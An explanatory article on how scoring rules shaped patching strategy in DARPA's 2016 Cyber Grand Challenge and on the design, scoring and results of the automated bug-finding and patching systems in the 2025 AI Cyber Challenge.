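Mayhem submitted nothing for roughly the last 30 of the 96 rounds, apparently because it was taking too long to receive data from the game. Its trouble may have begun earlier, since Team Shellphish describes it as offline for most of the second half and dates its last captured flag to round 49.

The ForAllSecure team noticed when Mayhem's network traffic disappeared. Even without a working exploit, the system was supposed to send something every round to confuse its rivals. The machines were sealed off from the outside, so the team could do little more than watch power use and temperature readings, which showed that the computers were still working hard on something. DARPA was showing the audience a replay from the start of the day, and Rebert had to go on stage and sound pleased about a lead while knowing that the system had since stopped submitting.

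Active defense made little difference. By the end of round 37, Mayhem led an idle machine by about 11,900 points. Over the next 58 rounds, its score in each round stayed within 100 points of the idle machine's, and it lost less than 400 points of its lead in total. Xandra kept patching and attacking throughout those rounds but closed the gap with Mayhem by only about 800 points, finishing 8,006 behind.

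Mayhem earned most of its lead between rounds 7 and 26, with exploits and a few well-chosen patches. In the first 49 rounds it exploited ten programs, more than any other system. But it scored as though it had been switched off for more than half the game, which should have made it easy to catch, and none of its six opponents came close.

### Replaying the game with other strategies

Shellphish could also use DARPA's data to calculate how Mechanical Phish would have done if it had found the same flaws and built the same exploits but patched by a different rule.

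| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch everything (actual) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Patch a program only after attacking it | 271,506 | 1st |

The never-patch replay uses the same harsh assumption as Shellphish's idle machine, that an exploit which has worked once will work in every later round. The two differ only in whether the system attacks, so the gap between them shows that Mechanical Phish's exploits were worth about 11,400 points. Its patching lost about 12,600. Mechanical Phish, the strongest attacker in the game, therefore scored slightly less than the idle machine. Team Shellphish calculated that it lost $250,000 in prize money by patching at all and $1.25 million by patching badly.

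Waiting to patch until after the system's own attack worked better for two reasons. The system could use its exploit before taking the program offline, and a successful exploit was evidence that others might find the same flaw. Rivals could also record the attack from the network and send it back, which gave the system another reason to patch after attacking. Successful exploits improved the estimate of *p* with almost no extra work, because the system was looking for exploits anyway.

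In *How Shall We Play a Game?*, Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017) tried to work out the right moves from information available during play. The group included members of both Shellphish and ForAllSecure. They treated each program as a separate game between Shellphish and a single opponent made up of all the other teams. They used the first 15 rounds to estimate how likely the opponent was to find a flaw. They then computed a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own, and had the simulated Shellphish play its equilibrium strategy.

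The simulated system started with no estimate of how many points a patch would lose, so it used zero. After a patch had run for one round, the system had the availability score and could compare the patch's continuing loss of points with the expected loss from attacks. The system scored 268,543 points and came second. In a separate test on the last rounds, the team estimated the opponent's abilities from the first 80 rounds, and the computed strategy improved the score on 5 of 11 programs and worsened none. Part of the improvement came from withdrawing some patches that lost more points than they saved.

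All these replays hold the rivals' behavior fixed. If Mechanical Phish had left its programs unpatched for longer, other systems might have kept attacking with exploits they abandoned in the real game. Shellphish also chose which rules to replay after seeing the results, and "patch after attacking" scores less than 1% above Mayhem's actual result. The replays are better evidence that patching everything was a mistake than that any particular alternative would have won.

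### Weak patches or a harsh rule?

One interpretation is that the defenders added little. The teams had two years to prepare and ran their systems on supercomputers, yet most would have scored higher if those systems had sat idle. Some of the patches broke programs, and others slowed them down. A company would have good reason to uninstall a security product that did this to its servers, no matter how many attacks it had blocked.

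The designers wanted the score to reflect this kind of judgment. Price and colleagues say the lost round imitated real services, where downtime is very costly and operators rarely tolerate it. It was also meant to stop systems from repeatedly replacing their programs as a defense, and it gave rivals time to inspect each new version. The designers set the free allowance for slowdowns at 5% to match what industry would accept in a security product. They also hoped the performance penalties would encourage teams to repair the actual flaw instead of adding general hardening, which usually uses more time and memory.

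On the other interpretation, the rule's penalty for patching was large relative to a threat that hardly materialized. Patching looked wasteful mainly because rivals never exploited 62 of the 82 programs. Yet all of the programs were exploitable, because DARPA's programmers had built flaws into them and had to supply a working exploit for each flaw. In the qualifier, the organizers ran these *reference exploits* against every submission, and an idle machine would have scored zero. They dropped the reference exploits from the final because they expected the systems to keep changing their programs in response to attacks, so a fixed exploit would soon stop working. Price and colleagues concede that keeping the exploits might have given the systems more reason to defend and shown their patching abilities better.

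They also conclude that a system would have done best to patch only in response to a successful attack. If a program is exploited for two rounds before going offline for its patch, the delay costs 200 points and the downtime another 200. If this happens to 24% of programs, the average cost is about 100 points per program, half the cost of patching everything in advance. But it is hard to tell when an attack has succeeded. A system could see that its program had crashed, but a crash might be harmless or a decoy, and Team Shellphish found that replaying the recorded traffic was also difficult. One finalist mostly waited for signs of a break-in before patching. It then left its patches in place even when they had reduced availability to zero, because at the last minute the team had removed the code for handling that.

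The second interpretation explains more of the scores. Xandra and Mechanical Phish blocked most of the attacks they faced and lost their points on programs that no machine in the final could exploit. The scores therefore reflect the attackers' weakness as much as the defenders' performance. Against opponents who could exploit all 82 programs, *p* would be close to 1, and a good patch would save more points than it lost with only three rounds left.

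The short life of the programs also mattered. A real server may run the same software for months. Even over a single week of five-minute rounds, *n* is 2,016, and the chance of attack needed to justify one round of downtime falls from 20% to 0.1%. But a continuing slowdown lowers the score in every round. If a patch permanently takes 5% off the availability score, the threshold never falls below 10%, however long the program runs.

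## What did the AI Cyber Challenge ask for, and how did its systems work?

Patching did not take software offline in the AI Cyber Challenge, and DARPA gave a correct patch three times as many points as a proof that the flaw existed. The patch had to repair the flaw itself. Hardening like that used in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge would have earned nothing, because a proof now only had to cause a crash, which such hardening did not prevent.

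### The final round

Over about 143 hours, the organizers sent each system 48 scored challenges. According to Zhang and colleagues, the challenges used 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest was libexif, a photo metadata library with 16,000 lines of code, and the largest was Wireshark. The projects contained 63 flaws known to the organizers, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Most were synthetic vulnerabilities, which the organizers modeled on old published flaws but wrote by hand so that a language model couldn't recall the answers from its training data. A few were real flaws found while the organizers were preparing the challenges.

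The organizers took the projects from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, or added them to it. Each project therefore had standard build instructions and at least one harness. The network tool nDPI had 55. For the semifinal, the organizers had adapted every project separately, which took a lot of engineering.

The challenges imitated two events in the life of a software project:

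- **Full scan.** Developers release a new version, and the system searches the whole codebase. There were 16 of these.
- **Delta scan.** Somebody submits a change to the code, and the system looks for flaws that the change introduced or exposed. There were 32 of these.

A flaw in the old code could count in a delta scan if the change made it reachable, for example by turning on a disabled feature. The changes with planted flaws ran from 163 to 1,407 lines. Eight delta scans had no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a real one. The change in one of those eight scans was more than a million lines long.

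The organizers also sent out 13 bug reports in SARIF, a standard format for the output of static analysis tools. These tools look for suspicious code without running it and raise many false alarms. The systems had to judge which reports described real flaws, and eight of them did.

Teams had six hours for a delta scan and 12 hours for a full scan, with up to eight challenges open at once, according to *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the technical report by the winner, Team Atlanta. Each team had $85,000 to spend on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on language models. If a system overspent, nothing it submitted afterwards counted, but spending didn't otherwise affect the score, and no team used up either budget. Team Atlanta planned for roughly 3,000 processor cores per delta scan and 1,500 per full scan. Model providers also limit how much text a customer can process per minute,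 so the organizers negotiated limits with Anthropic of more than four times the standard ones.

### The points

| Submission | Points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 1 to 2 | An input that reliably crashes the program through a harness |
| Patch | 3 to 6 | A source code change that removes a flaw and passes the project's tests |
| Verdict on a bug report | 0.5 to 1 | A correct judgment that the report is true or false |
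| Bundle | −7 to +7 | Correct links between findings about the same flaw |

Zhang and colleagues explain the weights by how much of a developer's time each answer saves, or wastes if it is wrong. The value of a proof, patch or verdict fell steadily from the full amount to half as the deadline approached:

time multiplier = 0.5 + time left ÷ (2 × total time)

Verdicts were timed from when the bug report arrived. A bundle with a proof and a patch added half their combined value to the score, plus 3 points if it also included the right bug report. For a flaw with no bug report, a system could therefore earn at most 2 points by only proving it, but 12 by also patching it and linking the patch to the proof.

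An incorrect link made the bundle's value negative. Zhang and colleagues give −7 points as the worst case. But under the formula in DARPA's scoring guide, the bonus for the bug report drops to zero when any link is wrong, which would limit the loss to 4 points.

DARPA then multiplied the total for each challenge by an *accuracy multiplier*:

accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the share of the system's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate. The formula matches the penalties that Zhang and colleagues report, about 6% at an accuracy of 50% and 13% at 40%. At 90%, the penalty is 0.01%. A duplicate of a valid proof didn't lower *r*. Neither did a patch that compiled but failed the project's tests, since human developers also revise patches after a failed test.

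Suppose a delta scan has one flaw and a six-hour limit. The system submits a good proof after 1.5 hours and a good patch after 3 hours. A bug report about the same flaw arrives at hour 2, when four hours remain, and the system correctly confirms it at hour 3, when three remain. It then bundles the proof, the patch and the confirmed report.

- proof: 2 × (0.5 + 4.5/12) = 1.75
- patch: 6 × (0.5 + 3/12) = 4.5
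- verdict: 1 × (0.5 + 3/8) = 0.875
- bundle: 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) + 3 = 6.125

The total is 13.25, and the multiplier is 1 because all four submissions were accurate. If the system had also submitted one useless patch, *r* would be 4/5 and the score would fall by only 0.02 points. Four useless patches would lower *r* to 1/2 and the score to 12.42.

If the system's only patch were wrong, the score would fall much further, to 1.64, because the patch would earn nothing, the bundle would lose 0.875 points, and *r* would be 1/2. The multiplier accounts for only about 0.1 points of that loss. The rules therefore penalized a few bad guesses lightly, as long as the system also submitted a good patch.

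### Which patches counted

A patch had to stop the crashes from every proof of the same flaw, whether the proof came from the system that wrote the patch, another team or the organizers. In DARPA's example, three teams submit four proofs of one flaw between them and the organizers have a fifth. A patch that stops only four of the five crashes earns nothing. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) describes the rule's purpose as rewarding patches that fix a flaw's root cause, since a patch that only filters out one crashing input would probably fail on others.

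In the semifinal, a system could score with a patch only after supplying its own proof of the flaw, and the organizers tested the patch against a single proof. The proof requirement held back systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws. In the final, a system could score with a patch for a flaw it had never triggered, if another team or the organizers had a proof of it.

DARPA also prohibited what it called "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a problem. In one example, a program frees the same piece of memory twice. Deleting every instruction that frees memory would stop the crash, but the program would then never release any memory. Patches also couldn't alter the harness or the tests, or prevent a sanitizer from detecting the error. Several tricks that earned defense points in 2015, such as exiting just before a crash, would have broken these rules or failed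 the tests.

Testing patches against every team's proofs gave teams a weak incentive to break one another's patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) reports that the company's system submitted extra proofs that might defeat rival patches, though it couldn't see those patches. Only the last of several duplicate proofs scored, and later proofs earned fewer points, so each extra proof also reduced the points available.

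### Fuzzers with help from language models

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel. The fuzzers got stuck at the same kinds of checks as in 2016, but Atlantis was the only 2025 finalist that used symbolic execution to get past them. Team Atlanta found that even the best existing tools for it needed substantial engineering before they could handle software of this size.

Most teams used language models to help the fuzzers instead. Six systems had a model write *seeds*, starting inputs for the fuzzer to mutate. At the beginning of a challenge, the model could read the harness to work out the required input format. Later, four of the systems identified code that the fuzzers had not reached and had the model write inputs to reach it. Theori (2025) says its agent could often reach new code this way even after the fuzzers had stopped making progress with a large collection of ready-made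 inputs.

The models usually wrote a short Python program to generate the seed instead of writing the seed directly. This suits formats with compressed data or checksums, which a model can't reliably write character by character but can produce with a few lines of code. Buttercup's models also put known attack patterns into the seeds, such as file names that point outside the folder a program is supposed to stay in. The flaw these file names exploit is called *path traversal*, and it matters a great deal in Java, where the language prevents most buffer overflows.

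Artiphishell's tool Grammar Guy had a model write a *grammar*, a set of rules for what a valid web address or database query looks like. The fuzzer generated inputs from the grammar, and the model revised the rules based on which code the inputs had not yet reached. Random changes to a valid database query mostly produce queries that the program rejects at once. A grammar lets the fuzzer vary the parts of a query while keeping it valid.

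### Models that write the crashing input

The other way to find a flaw was to have a model pick out suspicious code and then write an input to trigger the flaw. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) gives an example involving the web server nginx. A code change had added a "Black-List" header, a line in which a visitor's request could name an internet address to ban. The server copied the address into a 16-byte buffer without checking its length. RoboDuck's agent read the change and identified the function, the file and the mistake. It reported that a header with more than 16 digits or dots before the semicolon would cause a crash, and it included a sample header with twenty 1s. The same change contained two more flaws, and the agent found both with no false alarms.

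A full scan is harder because nothing indicates which part of the code is vulnerable. RoboDuck gave language models the code in pieces, sometimes a single function and sometimes several related files. It also ran Infer, a conventional static analysis tool, though about 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms in this setup. Together, these methods could produce tens of thousands of *bug candidates*, so RoboDuck sorted them in two steps.

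1. A model labeled each candidate "likely" or "unlikely" in a single word. RoboDuck used the probability that the model gave to each word, not just the answer, and turned it into a score between 0 and 1. This cost about $0.001 per candidate.
2. An agent investigated at most the top 20%, browsing the source code to check whether the flaw was real. This cost about $0.50 per candidate.

For 10,000 candidates, the two steps would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for having the agent investigate every one. But a real flaw with a low score never reaches the agent.

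RoboDuck then had to prove the flaw with an input that caused a crash. An agent first wrote an *input encoder*, a Python function that turned meaningful parts, such as a username and a password, into the exact bytes that the harness expected. RoboDuck tested the encoder separately and reused it for every later attempt on that harness, so the agent that wrote the proof only had to deal with the flaw itself. That agent sent questions about the source code to one helper agent and questions about failed attempts to another, which ran the program in a debugger. Three models worked on the same proof in parallel, and RoboDuck stopped the other two as soon as one produced a crash.

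FuzzingBrain had a simpler loop, which *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. For a delta scan, the system gave a model the code change and the harness, and told it to write a Python program that would create a crashing input. The system then ran the harness on that input. If there was no crash, it told the model which functions and branches the input had reached, and included three lines of code on either side of each branch. After up to five failed attempts, the system started again with a different company's model or a different version. For a full scan, it first listed the functions that a harness could reach and had models rank them by how likely they were to contain a flaw.

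The fuzzers and the models could also build on each other's failures. For example, if an agent working on the nginx flaw writes a correct Black-List header with only 15 digits, nothing crashes, but a fuzzer that starts from this input only has to make the number longer. A fuzzer starting from random bytes would first have to find the header's name by chance. Five systems passed their models' attempts to the fuzzers as seeds. FuzzingBrain kept each failed attempt in a shared folder for ten minutes before deleting it, and Theori saw cases where a fuzzer used the agent's attempts to reach the crash before the agent did.

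Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell also sent information from the fuzzers to the models. The fuzzers recorded which code they had reached, so the models could concentrate on the rest. These three systems used one agent to reach a suspicious line and another to cause the crash there, so when a fuzzer reached the line without triggering the flaw, they could give its input straight to the second agent.

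### From a crash to a patch

Another flaw in Theori's nginx example shows why knowing where a program crashes isn't enough to patch it correctly. The server kept a list of banned addresses. When a visitor's request removed the first address, the server freed the memory that held it but left the list pointing there. The crash came later, when a different function checked the next request against the list and read the freed memory. A patch that skipped this check would stop the crash but also let banned visitors in. The correct patch updates the list when the address is removed.

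All seven teams' systems repeated roughly the same loop. In four of them, it began with a separate *root-cause analysis*, in which an agent looked for the original mistake before the system wrote a patch. Buttercup could use up to 15 proofs of a flaw at this stage. Several inputs that crash a program in different places can reveal a shared mistake that would not be apparent from a single crash.

Each system then had its model generate a patch. The model received the sanitizer's crash report and any earlier failed patches, and could search the code for more information. FuzzingBrain had the model rewrite a whole function, then used the version-control tool Git to identify the changed lines. RoboDuck's agents wrote the changed lines directly, and ordinary software found where they belonged in the code and corrected small mismatches.

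Each system then validated the patch by applying it, compiling the program, and checking that the proof no longer caused a crash. Six of the seven systems, all but BugBuster, also ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the system sent the error message back to the model for another attempt. Artiphishell also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to see whether a slightly different input could still trigger the flaw. These steps were slow on large projects. Team Atlanta needed more than ten minutes to validate one nginx patch, which limited how many different patches its system could try.

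A system that submitted one patch for every proof would often submit several for the same flaw, and the extra ones counted as inaccurate. Four systems worked out the smallest set of patches that covered all their proofs. If one patch stops crashes A and B, a second stops only B, and a third stops C, the system needs to submit only the first and third. FuzzingBrain took a cruder approach, discarding patches with nearly identical text and submitting at most five for each flaw.

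Every team submitted proofs immediately, since a duplicate couldn't lower accuracy. Patches lost value over time, but a system that waited to submit one might find another proof that exposed a mistake in it, or a single patch that covered more crashes. Artiphishell waited at least an hour. Atlantis and Buttercup submitted as soon as they had calculated their set of patches, and recalculated it whenever a new proof appeared.

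### Patches without a proof

Some flaws are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger. A model may detect a missing length check immediately, but reaching that code might require validly encrypted input. RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse therefore sometimes submitted patches for flaws they had not proved.

Such a patch could rest on very little evidence, as it did in FuzzingBrain. For a delta scan, the system assumed that the flaw was in one of the changed functions. For a full scan, a model scored each reachable function from 1 to 10, and the system kept up to five that scored at least 7. A model then wrote a patch, assuming that one of these functions was flawed. With no crashing input to test, FuzzingBrain could only fuzz the patched program briefly and reject the patch if a crash appeared, so a patch that changed nothing important would often pass.

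A system with no other points on a challenge lost nothing if such guesses were wrong, because the accuracy multiplier could only reduce a score of zero. If one of three guesses was right, *r* was 1/3 and the system kept 80% of the patch's value. A correct patch submitted halfway through the challenge would then earn 3.6 points, more than a proof could earn at any time.

But if the system later found a proof, its wrong guesses would lower the score for everything else on the challenge. A proof would also let it test the patch before submitting it, so it had reason to wait, and waiting could never cut a patch's value by more than half. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and also required a record of success with proven patches. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed and submitted no more than three unproven patches per challenge. Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline,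 when a patch was worth little more than 3 points.

Atlantis could also produce patches without proofs, but Team Atlanta switched this off after long debate and tests on its own benchmark. The team credits RoboDuck with three correct patches of this kind. RoboDuck's low accuracy reduced its final score by 16.3 points. It finished 8.7 points behind Buttercup, so it would have placed second without the penalty. But Zhang and colleagues trace most of the wrong patches to bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges, so patches without proofs don't explain the whole penalty.

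### Seven designs

The table compares the systems' main design choices, based on Zhang and colleagues' study of the submitted code. The scores also depend heavily on which systems kept running for the whole round, so they don't reliably show which design was best.

| System | Did models write proofs? | Patching | Patches without proofs | Basis for judging bug reports | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
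| Atlantis | Yes | Eight separate agents | No | Its own proofs | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | Yes | Four agents in a fixed order | No | Its own proofs | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | Yes | One main agent with helpers | After 45 minutes | Its list of bug candidates | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | Yes | 13 strategies | After half the time | Its own proofs, then a model | 153.7 |
| Artiphishell | Yes | Two different patchers | No | A model | 135.9 |
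| BugBuster | No | One agent with 16 settings | No | A model, then its own proofs | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | No | Cheap models first, then expensive ones | 30 minutes before the deadline | A model | 9.6 |

A system that judged bug reports only by its own proofs could confirm a report but never reject one, since failing to find a flaw doesn't show that it isn't there. Atlantis and Buttercup therefore could not score on the five false reports. This made little difference to their scores because each verdict was worth at most one point.

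Team Atlanta built **Atlantis** as a group of largely independent systems. Three of them looked for flaws, one in C programs, one in Java programs and one in both. The C system modified programs heavily as it compiled them, which gave its fuzzers more information but could break the build. The system for both languages did not change the build and relied more on language models. If one method failed on a project, the other would probably keep working. The team applied the same reasoning to patching, combining six agents of its own with two open-source coding agents, Aider and SWE-agent. The system stopped when any of the eight produced a patch that passed validation. Atlantis was the only finalist with a custom model, a small one that the team had trained to find the relevant code for one of the agents.

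Even this design had shared weak points. To avoid patching harnesses, the team had set Atlantis to skip any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the deadline, the team learned from a test that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the practice projects. If the final had used such names, Atlantis would not have patched anything. The team fixed the rule in time, and the names in the final did not contain "fuzz" anyway.

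**Buttercup** followed a fixed plan, in keeping with a guiding principle from Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* that conventional software analysis works very well for certain problems. Four patching agents worked in sequence. The first found the root cause, the second chose a strategy, the third wrote the patch, and the fourth analyzed failures and sent corrections back to the others. Because each step was small, the team thought mid-priced models would be good enough and avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Buttercup still submitted the largest patch in the contest, at more than 300 lines, according to Trail of Bits (2025).

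**RoboDuck** gave its agents more freedom. Some of its developers had worked on Mayhem, the 2016 winner, but the team chose to rely mainly on language models, with fuzzing as a backup, partly because the system would then improve as the models did. RoboDuck was organized around a list of bug candidates. When a candidate passed the filter, the system started work on a proof and a patch at the same time. If a proof later worked despite the patch, the system started patching again with that proof as an extra test.

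Theori limited this freedom because it found that an agent with a general command line wasted effort. For example, an agent that searched the Linux source code for the word "main" could receive nine megabytes of text and stray from its task. Theori instead gave its agents a few narrow tools, such as one that displayed the definition of a named function. If a search produced too many results, the search tool returned an error with advice to narrow the search.

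**FuzzingBrain** ran 23 simple strategies in parallel on about 100 virtual machines. Most of the strategies were variations on the same conversation with a model. AI tools wrote more than 90% of FuzzingBrain's code.

**Artiphishell** had the widest range of techniques, with 53 components that a custom platform started as needed. One of its two patchers let an agent explore the code freely. The other used conventional analysis to find the relevant lines, then asked a model for a patch in a single step.

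**BugBuster** relied on conventional fuzzing and used models mainly for seeds and patches. It looked for "super patches" that could each fix several apparently unrelated crashes.

**Lacrosse** updated a cyber reasoning system that was almost ten years old. A central program distributed work to several hundred fuzzing agents, and several language models voted on which suspected flaws were worth patching.

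## How many flaws did the 2025 systems find, and why did they miss others?

The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of the final's 63 synthetic vulnerabilities, or 86%. In the semifinal a year earlier, the competing systems had found 22 of 59, or 37%. No single system in the final came close to 54. Researchers later triggered 34 of the 63 flaws using ordinary fuzzing without language models.

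### From 77% to 86%

DARPA first announced a lower percentage, 77%, or 54 of 70 flaws. That figure comes from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the awards ceremony slides by Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA. After a review by the competition's administrator, DARPA corrected the total to 63 and left the 54 unchanged. The correction doesn't explain why the total fell by seven. The slides counted 53 challenges, whereas Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges and five that the organizers didn't score because those challenges had no harness. The seven flaws may have been in those five. Both percentages still circulate because CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* and a DARPA podcast give the earlier figures.

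Pooling doesn't explain the rise from 37%, since the semifinal pooled results from many more systems than the final's seven. But the two rounds used different projects and flaws. The semifinal also confined the systems to a restrictive sandbox, while the finalists managed their own cloud computers. The models had improved too: Carney's slides list o3 and Claude Opus 4 among those the finalists used most, and neither existed at the time of the semifinal. The pooled figures don't show how much each change contributed.

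### What each system found

A pooled count includes every flaw that any of the seven systems found, but someone who installs one system gets only what that system can find. Zhang and colleagues report how many proofs the judges counted for each system and what share were valid, which gives the individual totals below. The points shown are after the penalty for inaccurate submissions.

| System | Flaws proved | Proof points | Patch points | Verdict points | Bundle points | Final score |
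|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 43 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | 28 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | 34 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | 28 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 |
| Artiphishell | 28 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 |
| BugBuster | 41 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

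The average is 29 flaws per system, but this overstates how many of the 63 planted flaws each system found, because the totals include real flaws that the organizers had not planted. For example, FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* counts six real flaws among its 28, which leaves 22 planted ones. Team Atlanta reports that Atlantis, the best system in the final, found six real flaws over the whole contest. If all six are among its 43, Atlantis proved about 37 of the 63 planted flaws, or 59%.

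BugBuster proved almost as many flaws as Atlantis but finished sixth. A bug in how it submitted patches lost it most of the patch points it might have earned, and therefore most of the bundle points.

### Scores and crashes

Atlantis won by 173 points, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between the teams to stability. The organizers released the challenges in seven phases over the 143 hours, and Atlantis scored in every phase. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on, but Buttercup's score stopped rising after the third phase and RoboDuck's after the fourth.

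The likely trigger was Wireshark, the network analyzer, which arrived in the third phase. Each of its 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes once compiled, so building them all took roughly a terabyte of disk space. A system that didn't manage its disks carefully could fill them and crash. RoboDuck may have added to its own problem by not cleaning up after finished challenges, since its records show language models still working on first-phase challenges during the third phase. These explanations are hypotheses. Nobody outside the teams can reconstruct exactly what went wrong, because each system spread its work over many computers and the teams chose which operating data to send to the organizers.

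Lacrosse failed because the computer that assigned all its work ran out of memory and never recovered. By then the system had produced more than 1,200 proofs, all of the same flaw.

Systems that kept running had bugs too. The Artiphishell team found that it had set its language-model budget incorrectly. Atlantis, the winning system, did nothing except send regular signals that it was still running during the challenges from Apache POI, a Java library for reading Microsoft Office files. Those challenges contained seven of the 63 flaws.

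A small bug could have a large effect because nobody was allowed to fix it during the scored round. In the second practice round, Buttercup processed three of 18 challenges and then crashed because of the length of a file name. When Trail of Bits later reran the round, Buttercup succeeded on all 18, so the practice score understated what its methods could do.

The judges counted 55 of the proofs from Theori's system, RoboDuck, and found 21 of them invalid. About two-thirds of its patches also failed. Without the resulting accuracy penalty, Theori would have finished second and won an extra $1.5 million.

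The scores measure whether a system can run unattended for six days on software it has never seen, which matters in practice. They are much weaker evidence about which methods find flaws best, because a system that crashed in the third phase earned nothing on later challenges, even those it would have found easy.

### How far plain fuzzing gets

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tested each of the 63 flaws to separate how hard the flaws were from how reliable the systems were. They used parallel fuzzing, which means running many copies of a fuzzer at once, and no language models. Fuzzing solved 34 flaws, the systems together solved another 22, and neither solved the remaining seven.

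| Language | Planted flaws | Solved by plain fuzzing | Solved only by the contest systems | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

If DARPA used the same definition when it counted 54 flaws as found, the seven systems also missed two flaws that plain fuzzing could trigger. These counts imply that the systems together found at least 90% of the C flaws and at most 78% of the Java flaws, although DARPA described the success rates in the two languages as similar.

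The large difference between C and Java in the fuzzing experiment has several causes. Java programs in the contest tended to expect highly structured input, such as XML, which random changes usually break. Many of the Java flaws made a program run forever or use up its memory, which a fuzzer detects slowly and poorly. The ready-made starting inputs that OSS-Fuzz supplies were also worse for Java. Among the C projects, the organizers made most of the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev easy to trigger so that those projects would test patching and the sorting of duplicates. These three projects contained 21 of the 40 C flaws.

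Five of the seven systems proved no more flaws than plain fuzzing did, even counting the real flaws they found. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system reliably combining plain fuzzing with basic patching agents would have finished in the top three. The estimate is surprising for a contest meant to show what language models add, but several of the researchers helped build or run the contest and had little reason to play down its results.

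Still, the fuzzing experiment was easier than the contest because the researchers ran it afterwards. Their fuzzers didn't have to set themselves up unattended on an unfamiliar project or share computers among many challenges at once. Knowing whether a fuzzer found each flaw also doesn't show how many points it would have earned under a scoring rule that rewarded speed. Fuzzing involves chance, so a second run might find a slightly different set of flaws.

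Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had a similar impression of the difficulty. The organizers had planted six flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, and his post *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) describes each one. In one, new code copied a web header called "X-Powered-By" into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. In another, the code looked up the current second in a list that had no entry for a leap second. Stenberg called the flaws "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools would find them, but he had not looked closely at the other projects.

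### What the language models added

Six of the systems each solved between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing could not. Zhang and colleagues credit most of this advantage to language models, because few teams had made other major improvements to their fuzzers. Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, which consisted mostly of basic fuzzing plus language models, each solved several of these flaws. Theori had built RoboDuck to be able to go from source code to a proof without any fuzzing.

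The scores by language fit this explanation. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, which relied heavily on models to write crashing inputs, earned the most points for Java proofs (31.6 and 29.7), ahead of Atlantis (27.0). In C, where fuzzing worked well, BugBuster used models only in supporting roles and came second with 49.1 points, behind Atlantis with 52.6. But nobody reran the systems with the models switched off, so the models' contribution has not been measured directly.

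Fifteen of the 22 extra finds were in delta scans, which gave the system the changed lines of code. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the models' ability to work from the changed code. Atlantis and BugBuster also had *directed fuzzing*, an older technique that steers a fuzzer toward chosen lines of code, but in the delta scans it found no flaws that systems without it had missed.

Reading the code helped systems solve one of the flaws planted in curl. The change that introduced it added support for an invented network protocol and contained a *null pointer dereference*, a mistake in which a program tries to use data at an address that was never filled in. Curl reached the new code through a *function pointer*, a variable that holds the address of the function to run, so the call didn't name the function. The harness also required its input to be a series of records, each with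 a type, a length and contents. If a fuzzer adds a byte to the contents without correcting the length, the harness misreads everything that follows. To solve the flaw, a system had to trace the function pointer to the right code and then pack a suitable request into valid records. Models also produced PDF files with embedded forms and Excel workbooks that made a program contact another server.

Other flaws could be triggered only by input that met a logical condition. In Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files, one planted flaw let an archive write files outside its own folder. The code removed "../", the instruction to go up one folder, from each file's path before decoding the path, when it should have decoded first. An attacker could therefore write "../" in URL encoding, as "%2E%2E%2F", which the first step left alone and the second turned back into "../". A fuzzer would have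 to produce this sequence by luck, but the trick is well known, and a model can read both steps in the source code.

### Why flaws went unfound

Systems that missed flaws plain fuzzing could find usually failed for reasons largely unrelated to vulnerability detection, such as being unable to run the software properly. The image library libavif used a different testing framework from most OSS-Fuzz projects and started its fuzzer in its own way, which broke assumptions the teams had built into their systems. PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, came with its own copy of the standard Java fuzzer, which replaced the modified copies the teams had installed.

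In other cases, the fuzzer could reach the flaw but the system didn't detect it. The flaw in the video decoder dav1d was a *signed integer overflow*, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space set aside for it. The most common sanitizer, AddressSanitizer, detects misuse of memory and doesn't report these overflows, but UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer does. Several teams had included it, but only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

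Systems also discarded valid proofs. One flaw in systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux computers, caused a crash only the second time the program processed the same input. A system that tested its proof once would get no crash and discard it, but the organizers would have seen the crash because they ran every proof 100 times by default.

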